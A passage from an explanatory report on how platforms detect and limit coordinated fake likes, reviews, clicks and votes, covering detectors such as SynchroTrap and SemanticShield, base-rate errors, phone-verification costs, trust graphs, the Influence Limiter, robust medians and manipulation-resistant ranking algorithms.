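The rule limits how fast a group can add likes. In the paper's illustration, with 20 users, five pages and a one-week window, a group that has already liked pages in bulk can add fewer than 20 likes a week to each page, or about three a day, however many accounts it has. Facebook could never limit individuals so strictly. In 2013 nobody knew how much a cleverer attack could achieve, because the answer depends on an unsolved problem about dense networks that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951.

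Staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had found and concluded that all 22 had obtained their likes by deceit. Only five used fake accounts. The other 17 exploited real people's accounts, mostly through malicious browser extensions, so a search for fake accounts would have missed them.

CopyCatch handles only actions that a user can take once, such as liking a page. According to the review *The Art of Social Bots* (2019), it also misses groups whose members share only some of their targets. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) introduces SynchroTrap, which also covers repeatable actions such as logins and photo uploads. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as a page or an internet address, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts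 is the number of matched actions divided by the total number of actions they took, counting each matched pair once. If one account took 8 actions, the other took 10, and 6 matched, the similarity is 6 ÷ (8 + 10 − 6) = 0.5. SynchroTrap then groups similar accounts into clusters.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than 2 million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Security staff checked random samples and confirmed 99.0% of the accounts flagged for page likes, and 99.7% to 100% of those flagged for other actions. Even at 99.0%, about 7,300 of the 730,000 accounts flagged for page likes would have been innocent. The samples also do not show how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed.

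Cao and colleagues suggest that campaigns synchronise for financial reasons. Attackers run many accounts from a few machines and have to meet their customers' deadlines. Fan clubs also have deadlines, such as an album release, but their members use their own phones, so shared internet addresses would not reveal them.

Dense-block methods put less emphasis on time and look for a set of accounts and a set of items with unusually many links between them. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) is designed to catch fraudsters who also review or follow honest targets to look normal. It scores a block by dividing the total weight of the links inside it by the number of accounts and items it contains. If 50 accounts all review the same 10 products, and each link counts as 1, the score is 500 ÷ 60 = 8.3. The accounts' reviews of other products don't change this score because they fall outside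 the block.

Looser coordination is harder to find. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports a test with fraudulent groups planted in Amazon review data. The FRAUDAR detection algorithm found tightly synchronised groups perfectly, but did much worse as members' choices overlapped less.

### Statistical detection of shilling profiles

Shilling detectors start from individual profiles. False profiles tend to contain unusual ratings for the item they promote, and to resemble each other too closely because the same program produced them. One older method, PCA-VarSelect, reduces each user's ratings to a few underlying patterns and looks for profiles that fit those patterns abnormally. Other methods start from a suspicious account and examine its neighbours, or cluster accounts that rate the same items.

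In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared four such methods on film ratings, news clicks and clothing reviews. They added one false user for every 100 genuine ones, using six published types of attack. Each cell below gives the share of false users the method caught, then the share of genuine users it wrongly flagged, both averaged over the six attacks.

| Method | Films (6,040 users) | News (50,000 users) | Clothing (10,560 users) |
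|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 21% / 17% | 34% / 44% | 26% / 32% |
| CBS (spreads suspicion between accounts) | 95% / 1.6% | 86% / 1.7% | 77% / 1.8% |
| GAGE (clusters accounts) | 40% / 25% | 83% / 5.3% | 89% / 6.5% |
| DGA-MFCA (looks for collusive behaviour) | 59% / 10% | 81% / 17% | 65% / 7.7% |

The methods' results vary widely around their averages. On the film data, PCA-VarSelect caught 75% of the false users in one early type of attack and none in the four newer types. DGA-MFCA caught every false user in the simplest attack on the film data, but none when the same attack targeted the news and clothing data. An operator that chose a detector from one good result could find that it misses every false user when the attack or the data are different.

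### Detectors that use language models

A fake account's activity can look statistically normal even when its items make no sense as one person's taste. SemanticShield, a detector built by Li, Zhou and colleagues, looks for such accounts. A lightweight filter first selects accounts that closely resemble another account or favour unpopular items. A small language model then uses the titles and descriptions of everything in each account's history to assess whether a genuine user would have chosen those items.

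On the film data, the check caught every false user and wrongly flagged 0.07% of genuine ones. On the clothing data, it caught 99.7% of false users and wrongly flagged 0.51% of genuine ones. It also caught at least 96.7% of the false users in two types of attack that were absent from its training. But this kind of check is unlikely to catch a fan campaign, because a fan who streams one singer all day has coherent taste.

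Other detectors analyse what accounts write. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested five such detectors by inserting AI-written campaigns about invented organisations and vague rumours into real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels on the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a campaign channel as more suspicious than an ordinary one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

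| What the detector compares | Score on the campaigns it suits | Score on harder campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | about 0.5 |
| Posting within the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 | 0.63–0.81 |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 |

The last detector uses a language model that turns each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so it can match an English sentence with a paraphrase or a Russian translation. It found every campaign in which each channel posted its message four times a day. When vague rumours appeared only once a day, its score still looked good, but a reviewer who checked the ten channels it ranked most suspicious would have found at most one from the campaign.

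A third approach is to detect AI-written posts. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, inserted messages written by GPT into real social media streams and compared several ways of recognising them. RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, did best. Grimme then combined its classifications across users, time periods and topics, so that clusters of AI-written posts about one subject stood out even though the classification of any single post was unreliable. The method recovered clear patterns from the planted campaigns. In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it showed growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

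The planted campaigns are firmer evidence than the election posts, because nobody has a list of the real campaigns in those posts. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) also points out that AI-text detectors make mistakes that vary with a text's length, genre and subject. The study uses detectors to compare overall levels of AI text and avoids firm verdicts on single documents. Combining verdicts removes random errors, but it cannot protect someone who uses AI to polish every post, because that person will trigger the detector each time.

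Timing and wording are less useful as evidence when AI agents run the accounts. *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates campaigns of this kind, warns that they can look scattered when an analyst examines one account at a time, even though the system coordinates them. Real people may also post messages that a central AI system has shaped. An operator therefore has to compare accounts over longer periods and across more signals, including what they promote and who benefits.

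### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 take part in campaigns. A detector catches 95% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In a campaign | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Ordinary | 9,990,000 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 109,400 |

Fewer than 9% of the flagged accounts belong to the campaign, even though the detector is good. Ordinary accounts outnumber campaign accounts by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more flags than the whole campaign could. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 9,500 ordinary accounts.

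SemanticShield would do better, though not well enough for automatic bans. About 59% of the accounts it flagged would be part of a campaign if its error rates on this platform matched those on film data, but only about 16% would be if they matched those on clothing data.

Before any flag, the odds that an account belongs to a campaign are 1 to 999. A flag is 95 times as likely for a campaign account as for an ordinary one (95% against 1%), so it raises the odds to 95 to 999. A second, equally accurate flag based on unrelated evidence raises them to 9,025 to 999, or a probability of about 90%. This favours judging accounts in groups, because a group offers many more chances than a single account to find independent evidence, such as a shared website, a reused watermark or the same few internet addresses.

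When Facebook used SynchroTrap, its security team ignored clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, because in its experience almost all the accounts in larger clusters were malicious. Within each remaining cluster, the system cancelled only actions that matched at least one action of every other member, which protected the genuine likes of people whose accounts attackers had hijacked. The accounts got a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs.

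Errors are tolerable when the measure is this mild. If a puzzle takes ten seconds, giving one to all 99,900 innocent people in the example would waste about 278 hours in total, whereas banning them would take away their accounts. A person should review the group before the platform applies a stronger measure.

### Acting together does not make people fake

The calculation with two flags works only if the flags are independent, and for real groups they often aren't. Fans who follow the same tutorial will like the same song in the same hour and use the same hashtags. An operator that treats these as separate clues counts one fact, that the fans acted together, several times. The operator can't tell from that fact whether the fans are real people or whether they enjoy the song.

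Breaking news produces the same traces as a coordinated campaign, but without an organiser. On 13 June 2025, when war broke out between Iran and Israel, the Telegram channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected published ten times as many posts about the region as on a typical day that summer. Even over the whole summer, a tenth of all forwarded posts moved from one channel to another within about two minutes. Much of this activity would look like a campaign if compared with a baseline from a quiet week.

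These mistakes are also more common in some communities than others. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the channels in one of the quiet campaigns, it wrongly flagged 17% of ordinary channels. The share was 29% for channels that collect open-source intelligence, 27% for those aligned with Iran, 2% for Palestinian and Arab channels and zero for Israeli ones. The detector based on wording showed the opposite pattern during the war, flagging 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. Some groups were very small (there were eight Israeli channels), and some of the flagged channels may have been coordinating. Still, an operator should check error rates separately for each community, because a detector can be accurate overall and still wrongly flag many of one side's ordinary users.

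Detectors cannot use similarity alone to distinguish a campaign's members from the people it has persuaded. In a simulated version of Telegram, ordinary channels that had seen a campaign's posts began to repeat its claims in their own words, and the detectors flagged many of them as members. Checking who made a claim first, and how each account behaved beforehand, may help distinguish them.

Some evidence bears on who controls an account. Facebook could trace likes to a malicious browser extension, which settles the question of control in a way that timing cannot. It is less clear who controlled the 68 TikTok accounts. Luceri and colleagues conclude that somebody ran them centrally. Months of posts in close succession would support that, but the study covers only two months, and volunteers sharing a folder of videos could leave many of the same traces. For the ranking, it may be enough to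 know that the accounts did not act independently, since a thousand likes that follow one plan are weaker evidence of quality than a thousand separate decisions.

### Why tests on planted attacks flatter a detector

Nearly every published error rate depends on tests with planted attacks, because these come with perfect labels, which real data lacks. Such tests usually make detection too easy.

The test datasets contain too many attackers. Li, Zhou and colleagues used 1%, ten times the share in the example above. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports noticeable effects on recommendations from as few as 0.05% of users, although it did not test its method against a platform's full defences. The samples can also be small. The film data has 6,040 genuine users, so SemanticShield's perfect score there is based on about 60 fake users per attack, and it wrongly flagged between two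 and six genuine users.

Designers usually know which attacks they want to detect. Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues point out in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks* that detectors trained on known or imagined attacks miss attacks the operator did not label. SemanticShield's success against two unfamiliar attacks is encouraging, but those attacks also came from published research and did not adapt after the detector had caught some of their accounts. Real campaigns do adapt, and they may use accounts with years of genuine history.

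Finally, the tests rarely include the ordinary users who are hardest to tell from a campaign, which can make the tests too easy. Simulating ordinary users with AI can instead make a test too hard. In the simulated Telegram, the ordinary channels all wrote in the style of one language model and reacted to the same news, so a typical channel looked about 40 times as coordinated as in the real data. The meaning-based detector scored only about 0.6 there, although it had caught the same type of campaign perfectly among real posts.

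An operator can get a more realistic estimate of a detector's accuracy from its own logs. Reviewing a random sample of flagged groups, as Facebook did, shows how many were flagged correctly, and reviewing a sample of unflagged activity gives some idea of what the detector misses. Running the detector on logs from past album releases, elections and days of breaking news shows how many fans and news readers it would have wrongly flagged.

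## Limiting the influence of each account

Every detector misses some campaigns, so an operator also needs defences that don't depend on knowing which accounts are manipulating the ranking. These defences limit how much every account can influence the ranking.

### Making accounts expensive

The simplest restriction is to make each account cost money or time, so that a fixed budget buys fewer of them. Most platforms ask new users for a phone number and text a code to it. A market has grown up to supply those codes in bulk from farms of SIM cards. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of one verification over the year to July 2025:

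| Country of the phone number | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID, neither of which a platform controls. Prices also vary by platform, from a global average of $0.08 for Meta and $0.10 for X to $1.02 for WhatsApp. About 250 playlists were enough to produce the 25-fold amplification in the Deezer model, and 250 accounts at $0.10 each would cost $25.

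High prices for phone numbers in one country do little to stop attackers who can register accounts with numbers from another. A Facebook account registered with a Russian number can post about American elections, and few readers will notice. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' numbers, so a campaign there needs local ones. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

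A platform can still make the phone check harder to pass. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large supplier's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM. Many platforms have learned to block cheap virtual numbers, but a physical SIM from an ordinary carrier looks much like a normal customer's.

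Some platforms ask for more than a phone number. In October 2026 X introduced a test of whether a human runs a suspect profile (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). Only flagged accounts have to take it, so it doesn't stop accounts that X's detectors miss. Attackers can also buy accounts that have already passed a check. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts that advertises some as real-name verified. Strict identity checks also shut out people who need to stay anonymous.

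An operator could instead ignore an account's actions until it reaches a certain age. This works against attackers in a hurry, but others can buy accounts that small vendors already create by hand and maintain. A shop could accept reviews only from people who bought the product, so each false review would cost at least the purchase price. But a seller who buys its own product gets most of that money back, and can also pay genuine customers for reviews. *On the negative impact of social influence in recommender systems* notes that sellers bribe users for ratings even though the rules forbid it.

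All of these measures assume that an attacker needs new accounts. Most of the CopyCatch groups that Facebook investigated used real people's accounts instead.

### Trust that spreads through a social graph

Another approach starts from a few people the operator has reason to trust and lets them vouch for others. Fake accounts gain nothing by vouching for each other until a trusted person vouches for one of them.

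Tournesol, a research project in which volunteers judge which YouTube videos deserve a wider audience, uses a system of this kind. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022), in *Solidago*, describe how it works. Users start with a trust score of 1 if they confirm an email address at a domain that doesn't hand out addresses freely, such as the World Health Organization's. Anyone can open several Proton Mail accounts, so an address there earns nothing. The algorithm, LipschiTrust, then repeats two steps until the scores settle:

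1. Each user passes on 80% of their trust, divided equally among the people they vouch for and five imaginary people.
2. Each user's new score is their starting score plus whatever they received, up to a maximum of 1.

The imaginary people are included so that users keep vouching for others. If users split their trust only among the real people they vouched for, each new vouch would take a lot away from the earlier ones, and users would stop vouching. The table shows what happens when a user with a score of 1 vouches for different numbers of newcomers.

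| Newcomers | Trust each receives | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.80 |

If the 1,000 newcomers are fakes who also vouch for each other, their combined trust rises to about 3.9, which is close to the maximum. Hoang and colleagues proved that one user's vouches can add at most β/(1 − β) times that user's own trust to the whole system, where β is the share passed on. With β = 0.8, the limit is four times the user's own trust, however many fakes there are. The researchers point out that EigenTrust, the older algorithm that inspired theirs, and its many variants don't guarantee such a limit.

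The protection depends on how careful the trusted people are. An attacker who fools ten of them could gain as much trust as 40 fully trusted users. The graph also excludes honest people who know nobody, because a user has trust only if a chain of vouches leads back to someone with a confirmed address.

Tournesol therefore gives users without trust a small share of the vote. On each video, their combined voting power is limited to 2 votes plus a tenth of the trusted users' total. If 30 fully trusted users have publicly rated a video, the limit is 5 votes. A hundred users without trust would then get 0.05 of a vote each, and if 900 fake accounts joined them, everyone's share would fall to 0.005. The fake accounts could not exceed the limit, but they would take nine-tenths of the honest users' voting power.

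### The Influence Limiter

Vouching depends on who knows whom. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed earning influence through useful ratings instead. Their method is similar to a prediction market, in which traders gain or lose according to whether they moved the price in the right direction. For each target user, it works as follows:

1. Somebody rates an item, and this changes the prediction of how much the target will like it.
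2. If the target later rates the item, the system compares the prediction's error just before and just after the earlier person's rating. The rater gets a credit if the error fell and a debit if it rose.
3. On the next item, the system shrinks the rater's effect so that the worst harm they could do is no more than their credits minus their debits, plus a small starting allowance of c/n.

Resnick and Sami call a recommender (n, c)-robust if an attacker who controls up to n fake accounts can never cause more than c in total immediate damage across all items. The operator chooses n and c. Under mild assumptions about how the attacker behaves, the limiter meets this standard because no account's harm can exceed its help by more than c/n.

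Suppose Ana is the target in the earlier example with Ben. Predictions run from 0 (she will dislike the video) to 1 (she will like it). The error is the squared difference between the prediction and her actual rating, so it can rise by at most 1. If the system makes only a fraction f of the change that Ben's rating would normally cause, the harm is therefore at most f, so f can safely equal Ben's current allowance. If c = 1 and n = 10, Ben's initial allowance is 0.1. The prediction for each of three videos is 0.5, and Ben's like would normally raise it to 0.9.

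| Video | Ben's allowance | Prediction after his like | Ana's rating | Error before and after | Credit or debit | New allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.540 | like | 0.250, 0.212 | +0.038 | 0.138 |
| 2 | 0.138 | 0.555 | like | 0.250, 0.198 | +0.052 | 0.191 |
| 3 | 0.191 | 0.576 | dislike | 0.250, 0.332 | −0.082 | 0.109 |

Ben misled Ana on the third video, but he had already helped her by slightly more than that, so he ends with a little more influence than he started with. Without the limiter, his third like would have raised the error by 0.56 instead of 0.082. If an account was wrong every time, its allowance would shrink towards zero and it could never add more than 0.1 to the error in total, so ten such accounts could add no more than 1.

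The method measures each rating's effect at the moment it arrives, so an account that repeats what others have already established gains almost no influence. It also gives people who want influence a reason to rate honestly. But the limit applies to net damage across all items. A seller could build up influence by rating other products accurately for a year, then use it all to promote one bad product. The people who bought that product would be worse off, even though the net damage stayed within the c/n margin. The method also needs targets to rate things, so on a service where people mostly watch without rating, it would have to infer their opinions from their behaviour.

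### What the limit costs in information

This protection also makes the system partly ignore honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami proved that the limiter discards information of order log(n/c) at most from each honest rater, in total across all their ratings.

The logarithm appears because influence grows by multiplication. While Ben's allowance is small, each correct like of the kind in the table raises it by nearly 40%. With c = 1, he would need 22 correct likes in a row to reach full influence if the operator planned for 1,000 fake accounts, and 43 if it planned for a million. Planning for a million instead of 1,000 doubles the logarithm, from 3 to 6 in base 10, so the bound on what the system discards from each honest person only doubles. This is a good tradeoff for regular users, but someone who rates five videos a year will never have much influence.

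*The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) proves that any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information of at least order log(n/c) from each genuine rater. This lower bound differs from the upper bound by a constant factor, so a better design might discard somewhat less.

The proof uses fake accounts that rate at random. Suppose each fake guesses whether the target will like an item, with an even chance of being right. Among 1,000 fakes, about one will get 10 guesses in a row right by luck. Among a million, about one will get 20 in a row. A system cannot safely give full influence to anyone whose record a lucky fake could match, so it also has to limit honest raters' influence until their records are longer.

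If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, some will match any record, however long. A system that had to withstand them all would have to ignore everyone's ratings, which would make it useless. The proof covers systems that judge people only by their ratings. Phone checks and vouching help because they supply evidence beyond ratings or limit the number of fakes. At the average British price, $10,000 buys 100,000 phone verifications, while at the Japanese price it buys about 2,000. That is a fiftyfold cut, but the base-10 logarithm of the number falls only from 5 to 3.3. Expensive accounts therefore do more for a system that simply counts votes, where the number of fake votes also falls fiftyfold.

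The guarantee also covers only immediate damage. It accounts for how much a rating worsens the current prediction, but not for how that rating changes the effect of later ones. This is a serious gap in collaborative filtering, because ratings also determine which users the system treats as similar. An attacker who knows the algorithm could leave the current prediction almost unchanged but cause the next honest rating to move it in the wrong direction, and the limiter would then debit the honest rater. The limiter also does not account for any later damage through the feedback loop. Resnick and Sami listed delayed damage as a problem for future work.

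A later protocol, from *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), drops the division between targets and raters. Members of a community repeatedly decide whether to deal with each other, and the protocol limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent member. The worst-case loss per user does not depend on the number of users. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. But because the protocol limits damage per member, an attacker who can add unlimited members remains a problem.

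### Votes that no single person can drag far

Many rankings need one public score for each item, usually the mean, which one extreme vote can move without limit. If five people give a video 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the mean is 3.2 and the median (the middle value) is 3. A sixth vote of 1,000 raises the mean to about 169 but the median only to 3.5. A five-star scale prevents votes of 1,000, but a single vote can still change the mean a lot when an item has few ratings.

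The median also has weaknesses. If nobody else has rated an item, one person sets its median. If 500 people vote 0 and 500 vote 10, any number in between splits them evenly, and one more vote of 10 makes the median 10. Both situations matter for a recommender, because most people rate only a tiny share of the catalogue and many items have no honest ratings.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, fix this with a modified median. The score is the value of z that minimises

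z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θₙ|

where θₙ is voter n's score and L is a limit the operator sets. The second part alone would give the ordinary median. It works as though each voter pulled the result towards their own score with the same force, however far away that score is. The first part acts like a spring that pulls the result back to zero, and the spring gets stronger as the result moves away. A single voter can therefore stretch it only by L, and F voters by F × L.

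With L = 0.1, one vote of 10 on an unrated item gives it a score of 0.1. Twenty such votes give it 2, and 100 give it 10. In the evenly split vote above, the score starts at 0 and the extra voter raises it to 0.1 instead of 10. But good items with few ratings also stay near zero. A smaller L gives more protection but requires more people to take part.

People also use rating scales differently, and adjusting for this gives attackers another way to manipulate scores. Someone who rates only excellent films may give a low score to a film that anyone else would score highly. Allouah and colleagues' full method, Mehestan, puts voters on a common scale by comparing pairs of voters on the items both have rated. A malicious voter could skew these comparisons and so distort honest voters' scores. Mehestan therefore limits each voter's effect on the adjustments too, using a limit of L/7 at every stage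 so that a voter's total effect on any item never exceeds L.

They also proved that if everyone has the same preferences but uses a different scale, Mehestan recovers those preferences once each item has more than

(8/L) × (largest gap between two items' true scores ÷ smallest gap)²

ratings, provided that every pair of voters has scored at least two of the same items and told them apart. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and L = 0.1, that comes to 1,280 ratings per item, which is more than most items on any platform receive.

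The simulations were more encouraging. In one, honest voters scored about 8% of the 300 items, while malicious voters scored all of them. Setting the influence limit L to 0.1 gave much better results than having no limit, and it reduced accuracy only slightly in tests without attackers. However, the simulated honest voters all agreed about which items were better, unlike real users.

Tournesol combines this approach with its trust scores. Its users compare two videos at a time and say which they would recommend more widely, and how strongly. The system turns the comparisons into scores for each person, puts these on a common scale, and combines them using a method related to the modified median that favours videos with broad approval. L is again 0.1, multiplied by a user's voting power. Only the 100 most active users with a trust score of at least 0.1 set the common scale, so fake accounts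 with no trust cannot distort that scale.

This limits how far fake accounts can move the score of a video that nobody else has rated. Untrusted accounts share at most 2 votes on such a video, however many accounts there are, so they can move its score by at most 0.2. Tournesol displays scores on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0.2 becomes about 20. Ten fully trusted users could raise the same video's displayed score to about 71.

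Hoang and colleagues report more than 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons since September 2023, or an average of about 11 comparisons for each video. These figures show that the method can run on a working site, but not that it can withstand a determined attack. In their simulations, a tight limit protected the scores better when many users were untrustworthy, and a looser limit was more accurate when most were honest. The simulations assumed that everyone with a confirmed address was trustworthy and that untrustworthy users vouched only for each other, so they did not test attackers who fool a trusted person.

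### Why these caps do little against real people

Members of a fan club already have phone numbers, old accounts and friends who will vouch for them. Many have also rated enough songs honestly to earn full influence under Resnick and Sami's method. That method would lower their reputations only if the listeners they reached disliked the song they were promoting.

Even when each voter's influence is capped, a group's combined influence grows with its size. If 50,000 members of a 500,000-member club took part, a cap of L = 0.1 per voter would let them move a score by up to 5,000, so the cap would not limit them on any ordinary scale. An operator also could not have stopped the playlist campaign by restricting how much each person did, because each playlist gained only one new song.

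Tightening the cap doesn't help either. If 1,000 fans and 4,000 other listeners vote on a song, the fans have 20% of the votes, and halving everyone's influence doesn't change that share. To reduce it, the operator needs a rule that considers how the votes relate to each other, or a learning algorithm that tolerates a certain number of false clicks, whoever makes them.

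## Ranking algorithms that tolerate false clicks and votes

Under some ranking rules, two false clicks lead to thousands of genuine ones, while other rules keep the damage roughly proportional to the number of false clicks.

### Why a "most popular" list magnifies a small push

Many news sites list their most-read articles. *News Recommender Systems with Feedback* (Prawesh and Padmanabhan, 2012) simulates a site with 200 articles that lists the ten most-read. Each of 100,000 readers picks a random article from the list with probability 0.9, and otherwise from the other 190. At the start, the tenth article has one more click than the eleventh.

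A listed article therefore gets 9% of all readers (0.9 ÷ 10), and an unlisted one gets about 0.05% (0.1 ÷ 190). By the end, the tenth article can expect about 9,000 new clicks and the eleventh about 53. Two false clicks at the start would have swapped their positions. Nearly all the clicks that followed would have come from genuine readers, so deleting the two false clicks a day later would not restore the order.

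Data from Digg shows a similar jump. Prawesh and Padmanabhan examined about 3 million votes on 3,553 stories that reached the site's front page in June 2009. Votes on the stories they plotted rose abruptly when the stories were promoted.

### Sampling in proportion to clicks

Prawesh and Padmanabhan propose an alternative in which the site draws the listed articles at random, giving each a chance proportional to its clicks. The site fills each additional place by drawing again from the articles it has not yet chosen. They also describe a general version that raises each click count to a power γ (gamma) before the draw. With γ = 0 every article has the same chance, with γ = 1 the chances are proportional to clicks, and a very large γ reproduces the ordinary top-ten list.

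The table shows the chance that each of ten articles fills a single featured place.

| Article | Clicks | Always show the most read | Proportional (γ = 1) | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100% | 20.0% | 39.6% |
| B | 199 | 0% | 19.9% | 38.8% |
| C | 150 | 0% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| D | 120 | 0% | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| E | 100 | 0% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| F | 80 | 0% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| G | 60 | 0% | 6.0% | 0.3% |
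| H | 50 | 0% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| I | 30 | 0% | 3.0% | 0.02% |
| J | 11 | 0% | 1.1% | under 0.001% |

Now suppose a campaign adds false clicks to article B.

| | Always show the most read | Proportional (γ = 1) | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's chance after 2 false clicks | 100% | 20.1% | 39.7% |
| B's chance after 50 false clicks | 100% | 23.7% | 60.8% |
| Average clicks of the featured article, before the campaign | 200 | 140 | 185 |

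Proportional sampling almost removes the benefit of a small push, but the featured article is on average 30% less popular. Setting γ to 4 recovers most of the lost popularity and still protects against two false clicks, though not against fifty.

In *Analysis of Probabilistic News Recommender Systems*, Prawesh and Padmanabhan (2012) tested the proportional version with 10 and 50 early false clicks on the eleventh article, and it resisted both. They compared it with an adaptation of the Influence Limiter that discounts clicks on articles gaining them unusually fast. The adaptation coped with 50 false clicks but could miss 10. The articles in the sampled lists had roughly a third fewer clicks than the true top ten. Prawesh and Padmanabhan call this a small loss, but it may matter to a publisher that earns money from page views.

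In a test without false clicks, γ close to 4 gave the best balance between showing popular articles and preserving the articles' natural shares of readership, with both goals weighted equally. Because the test included no false clicks, 4 is not a recommended setting for resisting campaigns. With two articles and readers who only read what the site recommends, any γ above 1 provably leads to one article eventually getting all the clicks, so an early push can still decide the winner. With γ = 1, the extra share a push creates neither grows nor shrinks on average.

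Prawesh and Padmanabhan (2014), in *The "Most Popular News" Recommender*, add that sampling removes the unfair penalty on whichever article just misses the list. Honest authors therefore also gain from the defence. But sampling does not reduce the influence of a large group. A fan club that supplies 20% of the clicks still gets about 20% of the places.

### How early false clicks fix a wrong order

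Click counts also depend on position, because people mostly look at the top of a page. A more careful system estimates how often people click an item when they see it, and experiments to improve its estimates. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) shows that a standard method for doing this is also easy to mislead.

In one model, a shop ranks n products for T customers who arrive one at a time. A genuine customer starts at the top and clicks each product with a fixed probability that the shop doesn't know. The customer stops after a click and may give up partway down the list. F of the customers are fake and can behave however they like, and the shop can't tell them from genuine ones. The shop wants to minimise regret, the number of genuine clicks it loses compared with always showing the best order.

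The standard method, upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each product an optimistic score, which is its observed click rate plus a margin for uncertainty, and ranks products from the highest score to the lowest. The margin is roughly √(log T ÷ η), where η (eta) is the number of times customers have seen the product. A product that has rarely been seen gets a large margin, which makes it more likely to be shown again.

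Golrezaei and colleagues consider two products. Every genuine customer who sees product 1 clicks it, half of those who see product 2 click it, and nobody looks beyond the top place. Product 1 should therefore come first. But suppose the earliest customers are fakes who don't click product 1 and later click product 2. After about log²T views without a click, product 1's margin has shrunk to about 1/√(log T). For a million customers that is 0.27, well below product 2's true click rate of 0.5. Product 2 takes the top place, and genuine customers never see product 1 again, so they cannot correct its score.

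The proof uses 4 log²T fakes for T customers, or about 760 for a million. The shop then loses half a click on nearly every later customer, about 500,000 clicks in all. Regret can therefore grow in proportion to T even though the number of fakes grows only as log²T.

The mistake lasts because the fake customers made a good product look bad. If they had only made product 2 look better than it was, it would have gone to the top, where genuine customers would soon have revealed its true click rate. An operator should therefore keep showing a few users the items that had poor early results.

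### Wider margins when the number of fakes is known

If the shop can estimate F, perhaps from past fraud, it can allow for the worst those fakes could have done. They can change a product's observed click rate by at most F/η, so Golrezaei and colleagues' first algorithm, Fake-Aware Ranking (FAR), adds this to the margin. It concludes that product j beats product i only when

rᵢ + mᵢ + F/ηᵢ ≤ rⱼ − mⱼ − F/ηⱼ

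Here r is the observed click rate and m is the ordinary margin for chance. In other words, the lowest plausible rate for j must be at least as high as the highest plausible rate for i. When this holds, FAR records the result and ranks j above i from then on. If the recorded comparisons allow several products in a position, FAR chooses the one customers have seen least.

Suppose there are 1,000 fakes and the observed click rates differ by 5 percentage points. The allowance for fakes alone requires 40,000 views of each product (2 × 1,000 ÷ 0.05) before FAR can decide, and it keeps experimenting until then. For a fixed set of products with clearly different click rates, its regret is of order log T + F, so each fake adds only a limited amount of regret.

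The calculation is the same whether the false clicks come from bots or fans. With 50,000 fans, the same decision would need 2 million views of each product. A large shop may get that many views for its best sellers, but not for most of its catalogue. The full formula also multiplies F by n², which makes the guarantee very weak when there are thousands of products.

### Parallel learners when it is not

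Most operators don't know F. Golrezaei and colleagues' second algorithm, Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC), runs about log₂T copies of the learner side by side. It assigns each customer to one copy at random, choosing level ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. Fakes cannot pick their level, so the higher levels get very few of them. With a million customers, of whom 1,000 are fake, the averages are:

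| Level | Share of customers | Fakes | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 500 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 31 | 31,250 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 977 |
| 15 | 1/32,768 | 0.03 | 31 |

Level 10 gets about one fake, so it can use much narrower margins than FAR, which has to allow for all 1,000. To cover bad luck, the formula in the proof still allows for about 28 fakes at each level when there are ten products. But level 10 also gets fewer than 1,000 customers, and would learn very slowly alone. FORC therefore shares information in both directions:

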